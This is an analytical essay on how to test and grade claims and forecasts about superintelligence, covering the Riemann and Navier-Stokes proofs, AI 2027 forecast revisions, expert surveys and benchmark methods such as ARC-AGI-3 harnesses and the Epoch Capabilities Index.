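The numbers in the right-hand column are invented to show what a serious test involves. Wang hasn't agreed to them, so a miss would count directly only against this version of the claim. A system only as good as the specialists would win 8 or more of 10 comparisons by luck about 5 percent of the time, so it would have almost no chance of passing in 18 fields. The list of fields should include some where good work is hard to check by computer, such as teaching or diplomacy. The test covers only capability. Whether AI has become the greatest contributor to progress also depends on deployment, so that would need separate evidence, such as where new medicines came from.

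Musk went further than Wang on the same day, writing that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Because his claim is about the present, readers can already ask for evidence in the 20 fields, and the Riemann proof covers one of them. At Davos, Musk gave dates for AI smarter than any human but no way to test whether it had arrived.

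Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much more exact prediction on 4 May 2026. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+". He gave 30 percent for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026. He also said what a miss would mean, which speakers rarely do. If AI R&D still needs humans at the end of 2028, he wrote, the current technology probably has some fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

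Clark's event still needs a tighter definition, because he describes it in two ways. Early in the essay it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end it is a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Training can mean running a recipe that people wrote, with small changes, while building a successor suggests that the system also finds the improvements. A strict criterion might require that a company give a frontier model a goal and a computing budget, that people step in only to stop something dangerous, and that the resulting model outperform the one that built it on tests an outside auditor chose beforehand. A smaller model wouldn't count, since Clark expected a demonstration of that kind sooner. The auditor would also need a rule for a company that has the ability but decides not to use it.

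Clark's numbers allow another check in January 2028. If he gives the event a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, then he gives it a 30 percent chance of happening during 2028. If 2027 passes without the event and there is no other new evidence, his estimate for the end of 2028 should fall from 60 percent to about 43 percent, which is 30 out of the remaining 70.

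The Brier score, a common way to grade a probability forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent will always score 0.25. If the event happens in time, Clark will score 0.16 and a sceptic who said 10 percent will score 0.81. If it doesn't, they will score 0.36 and 0.01. It takes more than one result to establish who forecasts well, but twenty can be enough.

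### Checks before the deadline

Waiting until 2028 is of little use to someone who has to decide something in 2026, so a good restatement includes earlier signs. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in October 2025, is the most careful example. In March 2025 Anthropic had told the White House that it expected powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood, an AI safety organization, turned this into three abilities:

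- AI can carry out AI R&D with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
- AI can do virtually all the remote research work at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people do remotely.

The prediction fails if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of success at about 6 percent. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood had to guess the company's own probability and settled on about 50 percent.

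It then worked backwards to the milestones that should come first if Anthropic was right. AI would speed up research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and it would take over research engineering entirely by December. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them 4 times as fast at coding, well ahead of schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo suspect that employees overestimate. Kokotajlo's own figure in August was 2 times, well behind schedule. A milestone judged by people's impressions of their own speed needs an outside measurement before it can be much of a test.

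Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened, though it conceded that the picture was complicated. By May 2026, Clark reported that the vast majority of people he met at the leading companies coded entirely through AI systems, so the forecast looks more early than wrong. It was also a poor choice of event, because the share of code AI writes doesn't show how much it speeds up work. In 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic kept, the company's employees reported working only 20 to 40 percent faster.

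### The research intern, due September 2026

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he said of the 2028 target, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts a system as a research intern if it can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

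The published evidence is mostly about how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. Across the research organization, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

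Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that last figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a workday to the total, so the figure shows that agents were used heavily, not how much research got done. OpenAI cautions that such numbers are easy to collect and hard to interpret. It also tracked how often agents succeeded, but did not announce a success rate that an intern had to reach.

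Stronger evidence had come before the deadline. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. Brown works for the company, but his comparison tests the "intern" claim more directly than a computing bill does. An outside judge could run the comparison properly, using 50 tasks of two to four days each, written by researchers from several universities. Half the submissions would come from human interns and half from agents, and the graders wouldn't know which was which.

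OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The definition is also modest, since someone else defines the task and directs the work.

To meet the March 2028 goal, the system would have to work without much of that help. OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision and advances both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Kahn takes this to mean a system that can set its own research questions. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided what to scale up. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and people often had to step in even on tasks of a few hours. OpenAI gave itself 18 months to close that gap. Clark's prediction requires more, because it involves no human participation,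 so OpenAI could reach its goal in March 2028 and Clark could still be wrong nine months later.

### What experts have forecast

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The date for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

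Those two forecasts are 69 years apart. This is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every job soon afterwards. The gap looks more like an effect of the questions' wording than of deployment. Sarma and colleagues discuss wording too, but they partly explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption in both questions. The gap is a reason not to rely on either date to within a decade or two.

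The paper's publication date can also mislead. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered the survey in 2023, before o3 and long before the Riemann proof. As of early 2026, no later survey of that size existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a smaller panel of experts that answers new questions over time. In results from November 2025, the median member expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". The panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

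A year later, this question is nearly settled. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). If the proof counts, a forecast of 81 percent earns a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30 percent earns 0.49. Whether it counts depends on the resolution criterion. Alpöge guided Claude part of the way, so a question about AI working alone might stay open. A question that required the prize to be awarded would stay open for years, because the Clay Mathematics Institute pays only after a proof has stood for two years in print.

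In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. News reports often contrast this result with the dates predicted by company heads, but the question was not about when AGI would arrive. The result is also hard to score now, because companies have since changed their methods and respondents could fairly say that today's systems use more than the approaches they had in mind. People who took it to mean that progress would soon stall have so far looked wrong.

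Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, have moved their AGI dates earlier, as the researchers did, but faster. Their median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has to use a definition of AGI that someone can check, which sets a lower bar than many other definitions, so its dates are earlier.

Experts have predicted nearer events better than their reputation suggests. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the milestones in a 2016 survey and found six forecasts too early and six too late, most of them by a little. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the well-known finding that experts predict AI no better than laypeople rested on a spreadsheet error. The old complaint that AGI is always 15 to 25 years away comes from a small set of predictions. It also doesn't fit recent surveys,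 in which the forecast date for AGI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

Short-term forecasts can also help test people whose main prediction is far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. Where the actual scores fell short of those predictions, that is slight evidence against the early dates. It is weaker evidence about the later dates, since someone may expect rapid gains on tests but doubt that the tests matter.

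### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario starts with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025, moves to AI that automates coding and then AI research, and ends with superintelligence by the close of 2027. Because it gives figures along the way, its authors could grade it long before the end of 2027.

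In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked AI 2027's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on time. They raised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent in July and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
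|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
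| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | No |

A pace relative to the scenario's can be converted into dates. The scenario's rapid takeoff runs from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would last from about December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would last from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario progress accelerates.

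The single percentage also combines measures that progressed at very different rates. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mainly from test scores and data centres. Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software research, had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. The reply was that company revenue, a measure of usefulness that customers pay for, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Uplift matters more to the scenario, whose second half depends on it, but revenue is far easier to measure. The length of coding tasks that AI could manage grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on whether one uses the authors' actual model or a chart that they had drawn wrongly.

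Part of the later improvement comes from counting different predictions. For the August grade, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it means that the 65 percent and 70 to 90 percent grades cover different sets of predictions. The forecasters called their prediction of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, then wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. An outside grader would have less freedom to reconsider the choice of measure afterward.

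By November, AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure. The AI Futures Project inferred from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times, a level the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. The table gives the year by which each saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, a standard closer to many definitions of superintelligence. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported a shift of about a year and a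 half, and the April dates follow from that.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast by years. He had delayed it, but by less than they said. They compared his old mode, the single most likely year, with the default date in the group's new model, which was based on Lifland's estimates rather than Kokotajlo's. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. The mode and median can differ even within one forecast. If a forecaster gives 5 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent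 to 2028, 12 percent to 2029 and the rest to later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the running total reaches 52 percent. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's mode was 2027 and his median was already 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The change in April 2026 came mainly from progress in coding. New models were completing longer tasks than the forecasters had expected, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of what it would take to fully automate coding.

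The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

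These forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that could be proved wrong and for revising them when the evidence changed. But their model was so far off within three months that it is weak evidence about the next twelve. Kokotajlo's median moved about three years later during 2025 and has since moved most of the way back, which suggests that any date he gives could be off by several years.

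The newest forecasts are also conditional. Since August the group has predicted what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies slow down in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecast will not have been tested. Anyone who wants to grade it should decide now what counts as a slowdown. A six-month halt across the industry would void the forecast, but OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models in the summer of 2026 probably would not.

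### What speakers stand to gain

A claim that superintelligence is near can help a company raise money, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. When Wang made his claim, Meta's models trailed those of its rivals, the Hindustan Times reported. In a follow-up post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he praised Meta for delaying the launch of its Muse model for months on safety grounds. But he based his argument on a competitor's achievement, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

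Forecasts from people at AI companies can be biased even when they are sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. As a group, they may therefore predict dates that are too early.

Many insiders now ask for measures that would cost their companies money. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier development is the most prominent case. The same month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In November he called for an industry-wide cap. About 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies have asked the US government to help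 them pace progress, according to Import AI, Clark's newsletter. Someone who only wanted to raise the share price would have little reason to ask for regulation.

Calls for restraint may also be self-interested. Companies that warn their product is dangerously powerful are also advertising its power, and a slowdown could protect those already ahead. Pachocki argued that the need for defensive systems was the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, which Kahn found hard to reconcile with Pachocki's wish for a slowdown. On balance, the calls for restraint are good evidence that these people believe their claims about the pace of progress, but weaker evidence that the claims are correct.

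People outside the companies have motives too. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but its November forecast came with an appeal to pause or slow frontier development, and an early date strengthens that appeal. A professor who has long dismissed current methods has a reputation to protect. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organization, often reach very different conclusions, so incentives can't explain all of the disagreement.

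Kokotajlo and colleagues sensibly argue that if nobody at the AI companies expected full automation of coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt it. Some insiders do expect it, so their opinion must count slightly in its favour, even though many of their coworkers disagree.

Offering someone a bet is a better way to learn their motives than guessing. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. People who expect either catastrophe or enormous wealth soon after AGI may see little point in winning money later, so the sceptic usually pays first and is repaid with interest if the date passes without the predicted event. The two sides still have to agree on what the event is and who decides whether it has happened. A speaker who won't do that even for a small sum probably hasn't settled what the claim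 means.

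## Measuring what today's systems can and cannot do

Wang's claim covers every field, so testing it requires a list of fields and, for each one, the best recent measurement and a note of which people it compares AI with. Bad results and missing results need separate counts. Suppose AI beats specialists in 5 of 20 fields, trails them in 3, and has no fair comparison in the other 12. The version of Wang's claim that requires 18 fields is then false today, because AI can lead in at most 17. If AI trailed in only 1 field and 14 had no fair comparison, the claim would be unproven but could still be true.

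An AI system's measured lead over humans can depend on which people it is compared with. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Skilled people from outside the subject score about 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing among the four options. Specialists score 81.2 percent, and by August 2026 the best model had reached 94.6 percent. A journalist could accurately report either that AI more than quadruples the human score or that it leads by 13 points.

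Results also depend on the kind of test. On the chemistry part of WMDP, which covers knowledge that could help someone make weapons, specialists score 43 percent and the best model scores 81 percent. A chemist usually knows one part of chemistry well, so a broad quiz favours a system that remembers something about every part. The model's higher score doesn't show that it could run a chemistry project.

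| Field | Test | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Problems left open for decades | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No accepted proof in 167 years |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 94.6%, by August 2026 | Specialists 81.2% |
| Hard exam questions in many subjects | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.7%, by April 2026 | No one person is an expert in all the subjects |
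| Learning unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up | People can solve every game |
| Open-ended projects lasting months | No good test | Unknown | Hard to judge even for people |

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence of superhuman ability and the closest practical substitute for DeepMind's comparison of AI with a whole research field. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that a single OpenAI release contained solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 of them.

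People contributed very different amounts to these results. In May a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. The company chose the problem as part of a larger set, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

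In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, from 1991, is that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The general proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Both results have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

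The Riemann proof was much more of a joint effort. Levent Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a note in which he says he set out to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work toward a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then took the lead. It suggested the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), and Alpöge acknowledged that he had only limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when Anthropic asked it to try in August, though it improved a related result. The two attempts may have used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much Alpöge added. Still, the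 November proof is better evidence of what an outstanding mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

A list of solved problems can also mislead because it omits the failures. An AI that solves 10 problems out of 20 is far more impressive than one that solves 10 out of 10,000, but both produce a list of 10 solved problems. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

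People may have been able to find a Riemann proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without it, has drafted a different proof of more than 900 pages, but says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo's proof eventually succeeds, AI will have solved the problem first, but the problem will not have been beyond human ability.

### Why mathematics suits AI

Computers can now check a mathematical proof step by step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks run on university computers. All 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled, Lean's core program accepted every one, and a separately written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on. The theorems also use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no hidden assumptions.

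Automatic checking lets a company run a model thousands of times and keep only the attempts that pass, without anyone reading the failures. In September OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents work on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It spent millions of dollars and had a solution within about a week, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Hospitals can't use this method to treat patients, because they can't try thousands of treatments on one person and keep the best result.

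Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the right thing. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) explains that mathematicians choose the questions and check that the Lean statements match what they mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted. For the Navier-Stokes result, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

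OpenAI also says it has proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It has given the 1,147-page proof to five physicists but has not published it. Until other people can examine the argument, the result shouldn't count in a tally of what AI can do.

The main dispute is how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including the work of making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because no existing program can tell a good wedding plan from a bad one. The proofs are good evidence of what AI can do in fields where a computer can grade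 the work, but claims about other fields need separate evidence.

### Unfamiliar games and the effect of the set-up

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, tests how efficiently a system learns something new. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 percent when the test came out.

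GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score, but only in one of the two set-ups compared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each set-up used a different harness, which is the software that shows a model the state of the game, sends back its moves and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 percent. The other harness used OpenAI's own memory features to preserve Astra's earlier reasoning between moves, and Astra scored 99.9 percent at a lower cost.

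Extra reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. Anyone who saw only the standard score would have badly underestimated the system.

ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. But the better set-up is the fairer test of what AI can do, because people who play the games don't lose their train of thought after every move.

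Astra also compared better with people than many researchers expected. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels when run in the better harness at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after AI learned to finish the games. Under Chollet's definition, which emphasizes learning from little experience, this result is stronger evidence of intelligence than a high score on a science quiz.

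The human baseline represents an ordinary successful player, not an expert. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. The original baseline was the second-best human player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was too strict in at least one level, where one unlucky early choice could put the best score out of reach. An easier baseline can raise a model's score without any change in the model, so scores from different months are comparable only if the scoring rule stayed the same.

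ARC Prize doesn't describe Astra as AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal, though the player has to discover it. Astra's result removes one well-known example of something people can do and AI can't, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which people disagree about the goal.

Developers can also tune a harness to a test. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Tycho adds a good deal of software around an existing model, including a way to build a working simulation of each game and test it against what happens in the game. This may be a good general method, but Tycho's developers could study the public games while they built it, so a perfect score there doesn't show how well it handles new ones. By contrast, Astra's 99.9 percent came from a set of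 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

### Tests that wear out or leak

A benchmark is most useful when models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Once they all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. The models released since 2024 score between 88 and 93 percent, a range so narrow that chance could explain the differences.

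Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. A chart of MMLU scores since 2024 would be almost flat, even though most of the advances in mathematics came in that period. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the best score rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent in April 2026, which still left room for improvement. The April figure predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is too old to show what AI cannot do now.

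A model that scored 99 percent on MMLU would raise suspicion, because it would have to match many of the wrong answers in the answer key. The most likely explanation would be contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in its training data. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend tests that add new questions every month or keep their questions secret.

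Leaked hints can contaminate a test even when the problem is unsolved, as the dispute over the Navier-Stokes result shows. The problem is whether the equations can break down, or "blow up", and the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a possible way to make them do so. Their method, called forcing, uses a term in the equations that most experts leave out. In August, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge used this method and AI models to prove that a simpler set of equations blows up.

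Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of this work and then set its own model to work on forcing. He and Alpöge had used an OpenAI product in their research. Buckmaster says in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that an OpenAI researcher said the model had no access to their prompts but would not say whether its training had included user data. OpenAI told reporters that its effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved.

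OpenAI's model finished a proof that nobody else had finished, whatever OpenAI knew. The dispute affects the narrower question of whether AI can find a promising approach as well as carry one out, because a hint about where to look may save years of work on a hard problem. The Navier-Stokes result is weak evidence on that question, and the unit distance result is better. Many experts also think of the Navier-Stokes problem without the forcing term and may regard the solution as a loophole, so there is some doubt about what the model solved.

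### Abilities that tests cover badly

AI systems have been worse at writing up mathematics than at doing it. Buckmaster said the models' English explanation of the August proof was barely readable, and he and Alpöge had to work through the steps one at a time. Alpöge's attempt to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems within two days of the announcement, but it leaves thirteen steps unproved and refers readers to the Lean code for some of the material it needs.

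This weakness may not last. On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it as well. Mathematicians have a much better chance of understanding the shorter proof, though it isn't necessarily clear.

Measuring factual reliability takes more than an accuracy score. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. The first gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The second gets 860 right, says it doesn't know the answer to 120, and gets 20 wrong. A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank the first higher, but the second makes a fifth as many false statements, and a doctor or lawyer would probably prefer it. So anyone who cites a high score as evidence of expertise should also report how often the system was wrong without expressing any doubt.

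Physical skill is harder to compare. At a Meta event in October 2026, a team from the University of Pittsburgh presented an assistive robot that uses Meta's vision models. The team was still planning to demonstrate a robot that could help a person eat, a task most adults could do with little training. One project doesn't establish what the best robots can do, and it may not count against a claim about superintelligence, because most definitions cover only intellectual tasks.

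Testing is most lacking for long, open-ended projects. Lee points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often depends on other people and its goals can change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about the quality of the finished result. Measuring how well people do such work is expensive too. At $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and a fair comparison needs many people and many tasks. The lack of results doesn't prove that AI would fail at these projects, but it means that nobody has collected the evidence needed to show that AI surpasses people at everything.

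### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Since single tests become less useful over time, the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models that have been tested on several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

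Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

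The formula produces an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Scores rise fastest around that point and level off toward 0 and 100 percent.

An invented example shows how the index compares models that took different tests. Test A has a difficulty of 140, and both tests have a slope of 0.1.

1. The first model scores 73 percent on Test A. The formula gives 73 percent when ability is 10 points above difficulty, so the model's ability is 150.
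2. The same model scores 50 percent on Test B, so Test B has a difficulty of 150.
3. A second model has taken only Test B and scores 73 percent. Its ability is therefore 160.
4. The second model is 20 points above the difficulty of Test A, so it should score about 88 percent there, although it has never taken it.

Epoch doesn't know the difficulties or slopes in advance. Its program estimates them together with the abilities by looking for the values that best fit all the scores, and gives a range of uncertainty for each model.

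The slopes matter because we can learn more from some benchmarks than from others. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

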